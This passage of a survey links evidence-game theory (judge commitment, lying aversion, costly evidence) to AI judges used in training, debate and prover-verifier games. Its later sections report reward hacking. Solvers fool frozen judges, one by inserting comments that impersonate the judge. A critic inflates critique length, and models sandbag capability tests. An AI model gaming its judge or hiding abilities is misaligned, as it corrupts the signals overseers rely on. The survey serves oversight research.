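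Ben-Porath and colleagues generalise this result in their 2023 draft. Commitment brings no gain if the judge's payoff from decision x by an advocate of type t has the form

v(t, x) = ν(t)u(t, x) + ψ(t)

where u is the advocate's payoff, and ν and ψ depend only on the type. The judge then cares about a type's chances only through that type's average payoff, so it gains nothing by replacing a gamble with a certain response. With two responses, payoffs can always be written in this form. With squared error they cannot, although squared error does satisfy the weaker condition in the theorem for several advocates with reliable evidence.

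The result allows for random evidence and for an advocate who has to search for it, but it covers only cases with one advocate. Ben-Porath and colleagues report that commitment can be valuable with two advocates and random evidence, even when the judge is only deciding which of them gets a single good.

Silva (2024), in *Information transmission in persuasion models with imperfect verification*, studies what a judge who accepts or rejects can learn by talking to the advocate before seeing a noisy signal. For example, the advocate may be a worker and the signal their sales record. If ability has one dimension and better workers tend to have better sales records, self-appraisals tell the judge nothing useful, because every good worker differs from every bad one in the same way.

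Self-appraisals become useful if workers can be good in different ways. Suppose 30% of workers have technical skills, 30% have social skills and 40% have neither. A firm gains 1 by promoting a skilled worker and loses 1 by promoting an unskilled one. Each skill has a test, which workers pass with probability 0.9 if they have the skill and 0.3 if they do not. A firm that does not consult its workers should promote anyone who passes at least one test, for an expected payoff of 0.354. If workers say beforehand which test should count, the payoff rises to 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42.

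The firm does not need commitment for this. If unskilled workers choose each test equally often, a worker who passes the chosen test is probably skilled and one who fails it is probably not, whatever happens on the other test. Silva notes that a judge choosing between two alternatives can always reach its best outcome this way, without commitment.

### Evidence that takes effort to gather

Even an adviser who shares the judge's aims may not want to do the research. Suppose the right budget for a project is either 0 or 2, with equal probability, and the adviser can find proof of which it is. The adviser minds squared errors as much as the judge does, but alone bears the cost of the research. Without evidence, an uncommitted judge sets the budget at 1, so the squared error is 1. If the judge commits to choosing 0 or 2 even without evidence, the expected squared error is ½ × 4 = 2. An adviser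 whose research costs 1.5 will therefore do it only if the judge commits this way.

Szalay (2005) develops this idea in *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options*, where a principal forbids compromises so that being uninformed has worse consequences. Li's *A Theory of Conservatism* (2001) applies similar reasoning to committees whose members share an aim but would each rather leave gathering evidence to the others. Such a committee can get its members to gather more evidence by committing to a more conservative standard of proof than it would later want to apply.

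When the advocate wants a particular decision, the judge can use its standard of proof to influence what the advocate brings. Preusser (2022), in *Costly Evidence and the Value of Commitment*, considers a regional government that invests in a project before asking an agency to fund it. Suppose the project's quality is between 0 and 1. The government chooses how risky the investment is, but the average quality is 0.4 whatever it chooses. It can prove the resulting quality to the agency, whose payoff from funding the project is the quality minus 0.5.

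An uncommitted agency funds any project with a quality of at least 0.5. If the government loses little by taking risks, it chooses an investment that reaches exactly 0.5 with probability 0.8 and otherwise fails completely. The agency's payoff is then zero, the same as if it had funded nothing.

If the agency instead commits to a standard of 0.8, the government chooses an investment that reaches it half the time, so the agency's expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. With a standard of 1, the project succeeds with probability 0.4 and the agency's expected payoff is 0.2. The agency needs to commit because it would gain by funding a project of quality 0.6, and the government would bring one if it expected the agency to fund it.

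It may also help to promise a more generous response than the evidence deserves. Suppose that the government can either leave the project at 0.4 or make it worth 1 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. The risky investment costs it half as much as funding is worth. If the agency funds only successes, the government's chance of funding is too low to justify the investment. But the agency can also promise to fund a sixth of complete failures, while refusing projects left at 0.4. The government's chance of funding is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5, just enough to cover its cost. The agency's payoff is

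0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 1/6 × 0.5 = 0.15

Preusser finds that it is often best for the judge to accept very good projects, reject middling ones and occasionally accept very bad ones. A court following such a rule would acquit defendants who were only slightly more likely to be guilty than the usual standard requires, so that prosecutors look for stronger evidence. It could also convict some people who were probably innocent. Preusser considers that level of commitment unrealistic and recommends finding other ways to encourage prosecutors to investigate.

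Whether a judge should be stricter or more lenient can depend on whose behaviour it most needs to influence. *Testing under Information Manipulation* (Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun, 2021) models a test in which both good and bad candidates can work to improve their results. If the standard's effect on bad candidates matters more, the judge should reinforce its initial opinion by being stricter when most candidates are likely to be bad and more lenient when most are likely to be good. It should do the opposite if the effect on good candidates matters more.

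More precise tests can make commitment more important. In *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (2026), candidates adjust their effort to a test's precision, and a more precise test can leave the judge worse off. A judge who hasn't committed still chooses the most precise test available, and candidates expect this. The judge can avoid the problem by committing to a less precise test or to a fixed standard for approval.

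### When it is costly to present and hear evidence

A judge also has to decide how much evidence to hear. Honryo (2012), in *Essays on Communication in Game Theory*, studies an advocate who presents evidence one piece at a time, at a cost to both sides. Suppose a founder wants an investment worth 10 to them. The founder is equally likely to be strong, with two favourable facts, or weak, with one. An investor gains 1 by backing a strong founder, loses 1 by backing a weak one, and pays 0.2 to hear a second fact.

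If only strong founders presented a first fact, the investor would not ask for a second, and weak founders would then present their one fact too. So in equilibrium, some weak founders present their fact, and the investor sometimes accepts after one fact and sometimes asks for another.

The investor can commit to a fixed requirement, such as always demanding two facts, or to accepting after one fact with some probability and otherwise asking for another. The best probability is the highest that still keeps weak founders away. It is 1/10 if each fact costs a founder 1 to present, and 6/10 if each costs 6.

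| Founder's cost per fact | Investor's payoff without commitment | With a fixed requirement | With random acceptance after one fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.46 |

When facts are expensive to present, the fixed requirement is worse than no commitment. A strong founder would have to spend 12 to get an investment worth 10, so would stay away. If the investor required only one fact, weak founders would come too. Without commitment, a strong founder presents the first fact, hoping it will be enough. If it isn't, the 6 already spent cannot be recovered, so the founder is willing to spend another 6 to get the investment. Some founders therefore lose money even though they get the investment.

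Random acceptance raises the investor's payoff without harming founders. Strong founders face the same chance of immediate acceptance as in the equilibrium without commitment, and weak founders expect to gain nothing in either case. The investor gains because it no longer spends time on weak founders or backs them by mistake. In the general model, Honryo likewise finds that the best random rule can benefit both sides, whereas the best fixed requirement may leave the judge better or worse off.

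The founder example does not contradict the result of Ben-Porath and colleagues for a judge who accepts or rejects, because their argument for perfect Bayesian equilibrium leaves out the cost of gathering or presenting evidence. With such costs, a weak founder can be indifferent between trying and staying away while the investor strongly prefers the founder to stay away. Ben-Porath and colleagues also assume that advocates know their types before they search for evidence, so their model does not cover Preusser's regional government, whose investment determines the project's quality.

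### Getting several people to search

A judge can encourage research by choosing who does it rather than by committing to a particular decision. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explain why two partisans may search harder than one neutral investigator. Suppose each side may have evidence in its favor, and a search for either side's evidence succeeds half the time. The judge departs from the status quo only if it sees evidence for only one side.

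If the judge rewards a neutral investigator for evidence that changes the decision, a single search earns the reward with probability 1/2. Searching for both sides' evidence also earns it with probability 1/2, because finding evidence for both sides leaves the decision unchanged. No such reward, however large, can make the second search worthwhile. Suppose instead that two advocates each earn a reward when the decision goes their way. When both search, each wins with probability 1/4, and an advocate who doesn't search never wins. A large enough reward will therefore get both to search.

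Che and Kartik found in 2009 that an adviser who disagrees with the judge may also work harder, because the adviser expects the evidence to bring the judge closer to the adviser's own opinion. According to Ben-Porath and colleagues, the judge has to weigh this extra effort against the greater chance that the adviser will hide unwelcome evidence.

Competition can also discourage people from gathering evidence if too many do so at once. *Sequential Mechanisms for Evidence Acquisition* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2026) studies candidates who want the same good and must pay to learn and prove their own value. Suppose there are two candidates, and each one's value to the judge is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Getting the good is worth 1 to a candidate, and obtaining evidence costs 0.6. If the judge asks both for evidence, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth only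 0.5, so neither will pay.

The best rule is to choose a candidate at random and ask for evidence. If this candidate proves a value above 2/3, the judge gives them the good. Otherwise, the judge asks the other candidate and chooses the better of the two. The judge does not say whether it has already asked anyone else, so a candidate who is asked has a 60% chance of winning on average, just enough to justify the cost.

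If candidates knew the order, the first would have only a 56% chance of winning, because the judge would ask a second candidate if the first one's value was low. The second, if asked, would have a 67% chance, because it would only have to beat a low value. The first would refuse to pay unless the judge lowered the threshold to about 0.55, which would reduce the winner's expected value from 0.660 to 0.652.

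The judge must also be able to keep its promise to stop asking. After one candidate has proved a value of 0.7, the judge could ask the other at no cost and might find someone better. But if candidates expected the judge always to ask both, neither would pay for evidence.

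## Do people in experiments behave as the theory predicts?

Hart and colleagues' theorem for a judge with many possible responses assumes that advocates care only about their reward and that the judge draws correct conclusions from silence. In experiments, some people dislike hiding the truth, and many are too trusting when an advocate stays silent. Either tendency can let the judge gain from commitment in cases where the theorem implies no gain.

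### A direct test of the theorem

*Evidence Games: Lying Aversion and Commitment* (Osun and Ozbay, 2025) tested the theorem in the laboratory with a simple evidence game. In the game, the judge sets the advocate's pay and wants it to match the quality of the advocate's work.

The experiment compares play with and without commitment. The theory predicts that the outcome is the same in both cases and that the judge's payments do not separate low-value advocates from high-value ones.

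Judges who could commit matched pay to performance more accurately than those who could not, and advocates earned more overall. Osun and Ozbay explain the difference by lying aversion, a reluctance to misreport or conceal even when it pays. In their model, an advocate with this reluctance may show unfavourable evidence even though silence would earn more, and a judge who can commit can exploit that.

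### How lying aversion makes commitment valuable

Lying aversion is well documented outside evidence games. In a classic experiment, participants roll a die in private, report the number, and earn more for higher numbers. *Mechanism Design with Moral Bidders* (2021) cites a meta-analysis by Abeler and colleagues in which participants in such experiments collected only about 25% of what they could have gained by lying. If the pay equalled the number reported, honest participants would average 3.5 and those who always reported a six would average 6, so collecting a quarter of the possible gain would mean averaging about 4.1.

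The example of the dean and the professor shows how this reluctance affects commitment. Professors are worth 90 with good evidence (probability 0.25), 60 with none (0.5) and 30 with bad evidence (0.25). Suppose half of those with bad evidence would give up as much as 12 in pay to avoid hiding it, and the other half don't mind hiding it.

A dean who has not committed to a rule pays a professor 30 if he shows bad evidence and at least 50 if he shows none. Showing bad evidence would therefore cost him at least 20, so even professors who are reluctant to hide it do so. The dean then pays 50 to those who show nothing, and her expected squared error is 150, as before.

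A committed dean can promise 40 for bad evidence and 52 for silence. The reluctant professors now lose only 12 by being honest, so they show their evidence, while the others stay silent and collect 52. The expected squared error is

0.5 × 8² + 0.125 × 22² + 0.125 × 10² = 105

The dean has to commit because she would rather pay 30 once she has seen the bad evidence, and professors who expected that would hide it. In the original problem, professors would hide bad evidence if she paid less for it than for silence. With lying aversion, half of the professors with bad evidence will still show it if she pays up to 12 less for it than for silence.

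A stronger aversion does not necessarily make commitment more valuable. If the reluctant half would give up as much as 40 to avoid hiding their evidence, they show it even to an uncommitted dean who pays them 30. Fewer of the silent professors are then hiding something, so the dean pays silent professors 54 instead of 50.

| Professors with bad evidence | Error without commitment | Error with commitment |
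|---|---|---|
| None mind hiding it | 150 | 150 |
| Half would give up as much as 12 to avoid hiding it | 150 | 105 |
| Half would give up as much as 40 to avoid hiding it | 90 | 90 |

Commitment therefore helps when honesty matters to advocates, but not enough to withstand the full penalty that an uncommitted judge would impose.

A designer can also strengthen people's reluctance to lie through wording. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026) considers a principal whose workers may collude against the principal. It compares pairs of games with identical strategies and payoffs. In one game of each pair, the workers report their information directly, so misreporting is an explicit lie. Making the lie explicit moves play towards the truth and benefits the principal, although standard theory treats the two games as the same.

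Staying silent is not literally a lie, however, so it is unclear what these advocates dislike. In *Deception Aversion* (Elmshauser, Friedman and Jo, 2025), many participants lied to avoid deceiving someone, and the estimates imply that 30% of participants are averse to deception. A false statement can leave a listener with a true belief, for instance when the listener expects exaggeration and allows for it. Conversely, an advocate in an evidence game can mislead the judge without lying, by staying silent.

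Under a fixed rule, what an advocate is paid for staying silent does not depend on what the judge believes, so an advocate who dislikes misleading people might feel freer to hide evidence, while one who dislikes concealment itself would not. A committed judge could therefore get less evidence from the first kind of advocate than from the second.

### Could something else explain the result?

Higher pay for advocates is harder to explain than better accuracy. If the judge minimises squared error, as the dean does, average pay should equal average value with or without commitment. An uncommitted judge who infers correctly pays each group its average value, so the averages match no matter who hides what. The best committed rule must also have the right average, because the judge could otherwise reduce the error by raising or lowering every payment by the same amount, which would not change what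 advocates show. In all the cases in the table above, professors earn 60 on average.

Lying aversion alone therefore predicts better accuracy and unchanged pay. Other explanations give different combinations:

| Explanation | Effect of commitment on accuracy | Effect on advocates' average pay |
|---|---|---|
| Uncommitted judges trust silence too much | Improves | Falls |
| Uncommitted judges are too suspicious of silence | Improves | Rises |
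| Uncommitted play settles on a worse equilibrium | Improves | Unchanged |
| Lying aversion, with the best committed rule | Improves | Unchanged |
| Lying aversion, with a slightly generous committed rule | Improves | Rises |

The first explanation predicts that commitment would change pay in the wrong direction. A dean who took silence as proof that there was no evidence would pay a silent professor 60, and professors would earn 67.5 on average. Committing to the best rule would lower that average to 60.

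Excessive suspicion fits both findings, and so does lying aversion if committed judges are slightly more generous than necessary. In the example, a dean who promised 57 for silence and 45 for bad evidence would raise average pay from 60 to 63.75 and still reduce the expected squared error from 150 to 123.75. Experimenters can distinguish the two explanations by checking whether advocates show unfavourable evidence when silence would earn them more, because suspicious judges give a self-interested advocate no reason to do that.

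A worse equilibrium is a less likely explanation. The simplest Dye problems, such as the dean's, have only one perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Where there are several, Gieczewski and Titova argue that groups of types would abandon the bad ones, but their argument requires that types can announce a joint change of behaviour. Participants who can only show or withhold evidence cannot announce anything, so a bad equilibrium could persist in a laboratory. It would still leave average pay unchanged under squared error.

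Participants might also misunderstand commitment. *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, an experiment in which the sender can commit, finds "commitment blindness". Some senders reveal too much when information is verifiable and too little when it is not. A similar blindness to the judge's commitment would not produce Osun and Ozbay's result, because advocates who ignored the announced rule would show the same evidence with or without it, and a judge who reasoned well would gain nothing by announcing one.

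### Judges who trust silence too much

Unravelling requires the judge to assume the worst about an advocate who stays silent. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people do this. In their simple game, a sender can disclose or withhold private information, and a receiver then acts. They paid participants in cash based on their own decisions, other people's decisions and chance. They also asked senders and receivers what they believed.

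Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond. Those expectations were accurate on average, so hiding bad news was a sensible response to the receivers they faced. Receivers also acted on their stated beliefs, but many of those beliefs were too favourable to silent senders unless the receivers had repeated feedback.

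Suppose, for illustration, that an advocate's value is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and that every advocate can prove it. A fully suspicious judge treats silence as 1, so everyone worth more than 1 speaks up and the judge never errs. If the judge instead treats silence as 2.5, advocates worth 1 and 2 both stay silent. The judge overrates the first by 1.5 and the second by 0.5, and the expected squared error is

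(1.5² + 0.5²)/5 = 0.5

Judges do not necessarily become more suspicious of missing evidence when more evidence can be disclosed. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports an experiment in which the number of attributes that a sender could disclose rose from one to two. Senders disclosed more unfavourable information because they expected receivers to be more suspicious of whatever they left out, particularly if they disclosed only one of the two attributes. Receivers did not become more suspicious. For example, a seller who proves that a phone has a good battery but says nothing about its camera has shown that proof is available, yet buyers do not become more suspicious about the camera.

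### A fixed rule as a remedy for poor inference

A judge who reasons badly after the fact can gain from a rule even when a rational judge cannot. In the example with five values, a rational judge needs no rule because unravelling is complete. The trusting judge could commit to treating silence as a value of 1, which would reduce the expected squared error from 0.5 to 0.

The rule helps in two ways. If the same two advocates stayed silent and the judge learned to respond to silence with their true average of 1.5, the error would fall to 0.1. The rest of the gain comes from the advocate worth 2, who speaks up after learning how harshly the rule treats silence.

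In the dean's problem, with professors who don't mind hiding evidence, only the first effect applies. Paying 60 for silence instead of 50 raises her expected squared error by 75, and a binding rule to pay 50 prevents that increase. The rule helps only by stopping the dean from paying the 60 she would choose through faulty reasoning, and it does not lead professors to reveal more evidence.

But someone has to work out the right rule. A dean who believes that silent professors have no evidence would gain nothing by writing the rule herself, because she would announce 60. The rule must come from someone who reasons better, or from records of how past cases turned out. In the dean's case, records of what silent professors were worth would give the right figure, 50, straight away. With the five values, the first set of records would give 1.5. Once the judge adopted that figure, only advocates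 worth 1 would stay silent, and the next set of records would give 1.

The repeated feedback that makes receivers more suspicious in Jin and colleagues' experiment could work in much the same way, and a judge who gets such feedback may not need a binding rule. Teaching is another option, and a VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure recommends that policymakers help customers "to understand the sound of silence".

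A rule can also do more harm than the mistake it corrects. Suppose the share of professors with evidence falls from 50% to 10%, still split equally between good and bad. Professors who stay silent are now worth about 58 on average. A trusting dean who pays them 60 adds only about 2 to the expected squared error, while a dean bound by the old rule to pay them 50 adds about 67.

### Where the theory does better

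People follow other parts of the theory more closely. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, by Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, studies senders who choose what to show from a larger pool of verifiable evidence, as a newspaper with room for only a few stories does. The results confirm the model's main qualitative predictions.

The claim that a judge would follow the best rule without being bound to it also has some support. In an earlier paper on their experiment about who chooses what to check, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2018) found that the judge's best reply to what advocates actually did was close to the optimal rule that Glazer and Rubinstein derived for a committed judge. This was true whether the judge or the advocate chose what to check. Advocates therefore behaved roughly as they must for the rule to be credible. Judges saw the advocate's best evidence more often when advocates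 chose what to check, but they did not earn significantly more or less.

Burdea and colleagues' finding is compatible with Osun and Ozbay's. It concerns what a judge would do if it responded perfectly to the advocates it faced, whereas Osun and Ozbay compare how real judges fared with and without commitment.

### Several advocates

The theorem for several advocates does not appear to have been tested in this way. Some experiments include competing advocates, but no published one appears to compare judges who can commit with judges who cannot when each advocate has its own verifiable evidence.

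Minozzi and Woon (2012) study a related game in which competing senders differ in their aversion to lying. Senders can exaggerate, so their messages prove nothing. In early rounds, participants who read instructions in political language exaggerated more in line with their biases than those who read them in abstract language. If a political setting weakens lying aversion, a committed judge would have less of it to exploit there than in a neutral laboratory.

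Lying aversion could make commitment valuable with several advocates too. Return to the dean with one post, who can hire the professor or a rival worth 55. Suppose that every professor with bad evidence would give up a one-in-five chance of the post to avoid hiding it. The dean can commit to hiring a silent professor with probability 0.2 and never hiring one who shows bad evidence. Those with bad evidence then show it, and the person hired is worth

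63.75 + 2.5 × 0.2 = 64.25

on average. Without commitment, the dean would hire every silent professor once the bad evidence was out in the open, and professors would go back to hiding it. In equilibrium, just enough of them hide it to make a silent professor worth 55, the same as the rival, and the dean gets only 63.75.

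## Does training an AI judge commit it to a decision rule?

An AI model keeps responding in the same way until someone changes it, whereas a person can abandon a rule they have announced. Developers use AI models as judges when they train other models, and they determine how committed a judge is to its decision rule by choosing whether to update it during that training.

One use for such a judge is AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents see a question, give answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards each agent for winning. If one agent recommends a holiday in Bali, the other might object that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time,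 and the first might reply that an express service takes only two weeks. The proposal depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict people's verdicts and using it to judge most debates.

When a question comes with more material than the judge can take in, the agents in a debate may reveal small parts of it as evidence. Debate works only if they cannot falsify what they reveal. In the 2018 experiment, the agents argued about which digit an image showed, and the judge was an AI model that saw only a few pixels. With six pixels revealed in a debate, the judge named the right digit 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% without debate.

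### Who moves first in training?

In game theory terms, an AI judge is a function from transcripts to verdicts. If the developers freeze the judge's parameters and then train debaters against it, this function serves as a committed decision rule. The debaters do not have to know the rule in advance, because training reinforces whatever presentations the judge rewards and so moves them towards a best reply. Game theorists call a player who fixes a strategy first the leader and a player who replies the follower. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader chooses the best strategy it can, anticipating the follower's best reply, and the follower gives that reply.

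If the developers instead keep retraining the judge to give the right verdict on the debaters' current output, the judge approaches an ex post response, because its verdict on each presentation comes to reflect which types are currently making that presentation. Either way, the developers are the ones who commit or fail to commit, since the model has no control over its own retraining.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies AI agents whose aims and abilities the designer does not know. The designer commits in advance to how it will reward each action. An agent can hide an ability but cannot fake one, so passing a test is verifiable evidence of ability. In one example, a developer tests a model before deciding which actions to permit, and the model may underperform on purpose. If more capable models are less biased, the developer does as well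 as if it knew each model's ability and bias. If more capable models are more biased, the developer can do no better than offer every model the same set of actions. Bergemann and colleagues cite the theorems on evidence games by Hart and colleagues and by Ben-Porath and colleagues, but still assume commitment. They leave for future work the case in which the designer can revise the mechanism after seeing what the agents do.

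### How retraining can undo a good rule

The earlier example of the foundation with three possible responses shows what such revision could do. The payoffs are invented, and the example does not describe a real training run. Suppose an AI judge awards the grants and AI advocates present the applications. As before, applicants with small projects deserve a half grant and have a document to show, while those with large projects deserve a full grant but have no evidence. The judge's initial rule is to give a half grant to applicants who show the document and refuse everyone else.

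| Stage | Response to silence | Advocates for small projects | Foundation's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge frozen, advocates trained | Refusal | Show the document | 0.6 |
| Judge retrained on those transcripts | Full grant | Still show the document | 1.0 |
| Advocates trained again | Full grant | Hide the document | −0.2 |
| Judge retrained again | Half grant | Hide the document | 0.2 |

In the first set of transcripts, every silent applicant has a large project, so retraining teaches the judge to give silent applicants a full grant. The judge is then perfectly accurate until advocates for small projects learn that they get more by withholding the document. After the last stage, these advocates get a half grant whether they show the document or not, so they have no reason to go back to showing it. A developer who looked only at the judge's accuracy straight after the first retraining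 would have thought the retraining was a success.

If a judge can only accept or reject, its best rule is also ex post optimal in some equilibrium, so if training reaches that equilibrium, further retraining won't change the rule. But training may not reach it. In the television producer's case, the pretenders may keep switching from one statement to the other as retraining changes the rule to catch them.

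### Which orders of play produce reliable verification?

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared orders of play in a game between two neural networks. A powerful but untrusted prover sends a message about a yes-or-no question to a weaker, trusted verifier, which answers the question. Training rewards the verifier for correct answers and the prover whenever the verifier answers yes, whether or not that is correct.

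The aim is for the verifier to learn a rule that is complete and sound. A complete rule lets some prover convince the verifier whenever the right answer is yes, and a sound rule lets no prover convince it when the right answer is no.

Choosing a strategy here means fixing the network's parameters. Anil and colleagues distinguish eight versions of the game, according to who chooses first and when the players see the particular problem. These fall into four groups:

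| Who chooses first | When the problem appears | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | After the verifier has chosen | Every equilibrium is complete and sound |
| Both choose at once | After both have chosen | Some equilibria are complete and sound, but in others the verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover | After both have chosen | The prover avoids revealing anything useful |
| Anyone | Before the verifier has chosen | The verifier can simply output the right answer, so it need not learn to check proofs |

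The verifier gains from going first because the prover then has to adapt to it. A verifier with an unreliable rule could switch to a reliable one, and the prover would respond by sending correct proofs, so an unreliable rule cannot be part of an equilibrium. This argument assumes that the verifier can follow a reliable rule.

If the prover goes first, the verifier will use anything the prover's messages reveal about the right answer. With the loss functions in the paper, the prover does best by making its messages uninformative. Anil and colleagues call this strategy "flood-the-zone", after the media tactic of releasing so much material that people cannot tell what is true.

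If the verifier and prover choose their strategies at the same time, they may get stuck in a situation where the verifier ignores all messages and the prover sends no proofs, like Milgrom's buyer and salesman.

Anil and colleagues also prove that every equilibrium in which the verifier moves first is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the verifier and prover move at the same time. The value of commitment is therefore zero, which agrees with Glazer and Rubinstein's result for judges who accept or reject. Moving first still helps in practice because it rules out the equilibria in which the verifier ignores the prover.

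The first experiment was a simple evidence game. The prover saw a 0 or a 1 and was trained to get the verifier to say 1 in either case. One message was available only when the number was 1, another only when it was 0, and the rest were always available and proved nothing. The verifier learned to say 1 only after the message that proved the number was 1. In the second experiment, the verifier had to find a coloured plus sign in an image but could look at only part of the image, so it relied on the prover to tell it where to look.

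To test the verifiers, Anil and colleagues froze them and then either trained the prover further or searched directly for messages that would make them accept. The frozen verifiers accepted every case they should have, and at least 99% of the cases they accepted were correct. For comparison, the researchers trained other verifiers alongside provers whose goal was always the right answer. After the same attacks, none of the cases that these verifiers accepted were correct. Because they had trained only with honest provers, they had learned to accept messages without checking them.

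In theory, the verifier should lead, but the experiments did not impose that order. Calculating how a leader should anticipate the follower's reply takes a lot of computation, so Anil and colleagues updated the two networks in turn. In the first experiment, they updated the verifier five times for each prover update. The tests with frozen verifiers then checked whether training had found a rule that would also work for a leader.

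### Why the slower learner leads

When both sides keep learning, neither clearly moves first. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) show that the order of play depends on how often each side updates. They study decision-makers such as banks and online platforms, whose users change their behaviour to get better results from an algorithm.

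If a company leaves a spam filter in place for months, spammers will look for emails that get past it, so the company leads. If the company instead retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the filter will adapt well before their next change. A sensible spammer therefore chooses emails that will do well against the retrained filter, which makes the spammers the leaders. Drivers on ride-sharing platforms sometimes lead in the same way, by logging off together, waiting for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the shortage, and then logging back on.

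Zrnic and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, learning converges to the equilibrium in which the slower side leads. If a developer retrains a judge very quickly, the judge may therefore lose its commitment and the advocates may gain it.

In the foundation example, this would benefit the advocates. Suppose again that a full grant is worth 2 to an applicant, a half grant 1 and a refusal 0. An advocate model that anticipated the judge's retraining would hide the document for just under two thirds of small projects, and the judge would then learn to give every silent applicant a full grant. Applicants would get about 1.8 on average, and the foundation would get about 0.2, compared with 0.6 when it commits to refusing silent applicants.

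But following is not always worse for the decision-maker. Zrnic and colleagues find that both sides prefer the users to lead when the decision-maker uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method of classification, and users can change their features but not their true category. This finding may not carry over to evidence games, because these users can alter their features at a cost, whereas advocates in an evidence game can show or hide evidence but not forge it.

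Researchers who train language models do not agree on who should lead. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes a method that makes the language model the leader and the reward model, which scores its answers, the follower. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) makes the reward model's provider the leader instead.

### What happens when models train against a frozen judge?

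Recent experiments show that a frozen judge can be a poor guide. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models to solve grade-school mathematics problems. The reward came from a frozen judge that saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. These are some of the results after 150 training steps, measured on problems that the models had not trained on:

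| Size of judge (parameters) | Size of solver (parameters) | Correct answers, before and after | Answers the judge accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.5 billion | 33%, 9% | 68%, 100% |
| 3 billion | 0.5 billion | 33%, 25% | 57%, 91% |
| 7 billion | 0.5 billion | 33%, 33% | 47%, 58% |
| 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 61%, 43% | 78%, 99% |
| 7 billion | 1.5 billion | 61%, 61% | 66%, 78% |

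The solvers became more convincing without becoming more accurate. The largest of these judges accepted one answer in which every step was right except the last, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31. When Wang rewarded the larger solver for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, so the judge had limited its accuracy. The smaller solver showed no clear gain even with that reward.

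Judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less in the end. But even the judge with 7 billion parameters, which at first accepted about a fifth of wrong answers, ended up accepting about half. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for medical and scientific questions, where the judge checks answers against a list of criteria. A stronger judge reduced the exploitation but did not end it. Training led that judge to mark additional criteria as met, and a panel of reference models disagreed with between 15% and 28% of those new judgments.

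Some frozen judges are harder to exploit when they reason before giving a score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against such judges also earned rising scores from a stronger judge not used in training. Models trained against non-reasoning judges earned high scores only from those judges. But the stronger judge was also an AI model, so its higher scores don't prove that the answers improved.

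### Adding an opponent

Developers can also improve the procedure around a frozen judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve difficult mathematics problems, with a weaker frozen model as the judge. They compared an arrangement in which the judge saw only the solution with one in which a critic first argued that the solution was wrong. A single model played both solver and critic, and the critic received more reward when the solver received less.

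Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments that impersonated it. About 90% of solutions contained these comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's approval rose while accuracy fell. With a critic, the accuracy of the judge's verdicts stayed roughly steady for much longer, and the solver kept most of what it had learned.

| Source of the solver's reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
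|---|---|
| Frozen judge alone | 72.6% |
| Frozen judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with correct answers. More important in practice, the developers did not have to know when to stop training. Without correct answers, they could not have seen the solver's accuracy falling.

In early trials without a word limit, the critic also exploited the judge, writing longer and longer critiques and winning almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to exploit the judge unless developers impose limits of this kind. The critic also had to learn alongside the solver, because a frozen critic did no better than none.

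*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studied debates without any further training and found that critiques helped only when two conditions were met. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), also found that opposition makes a fixed judge harder to exploit. It used questions about short stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine, so they served as verifiable evidence. The researchers trained the judge once on human verdicts about earlier debates, and never on transcripts from the debaters they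 were training.

Training the debaters to win made this judge 4 percentage points more accurate. Training a consultant, which argued for an assigned answer without an opponent, made the consultant more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate. The debaters came to quote almost twice as many words from the story, while the consultants appeared to quote less. Debaters who did well with this judge also did well with a different one (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation was much weaker for consultants (0.51). This suggests the consultants had partly learned tricks that worked on one judge in particular.

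Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that rebuttals mattered. The judge was just as accurate when the debaters couldn't respond to each other, so the gain seems to have come from the judge seeing evidence for both answers.

### A fixed rule may be a bad one

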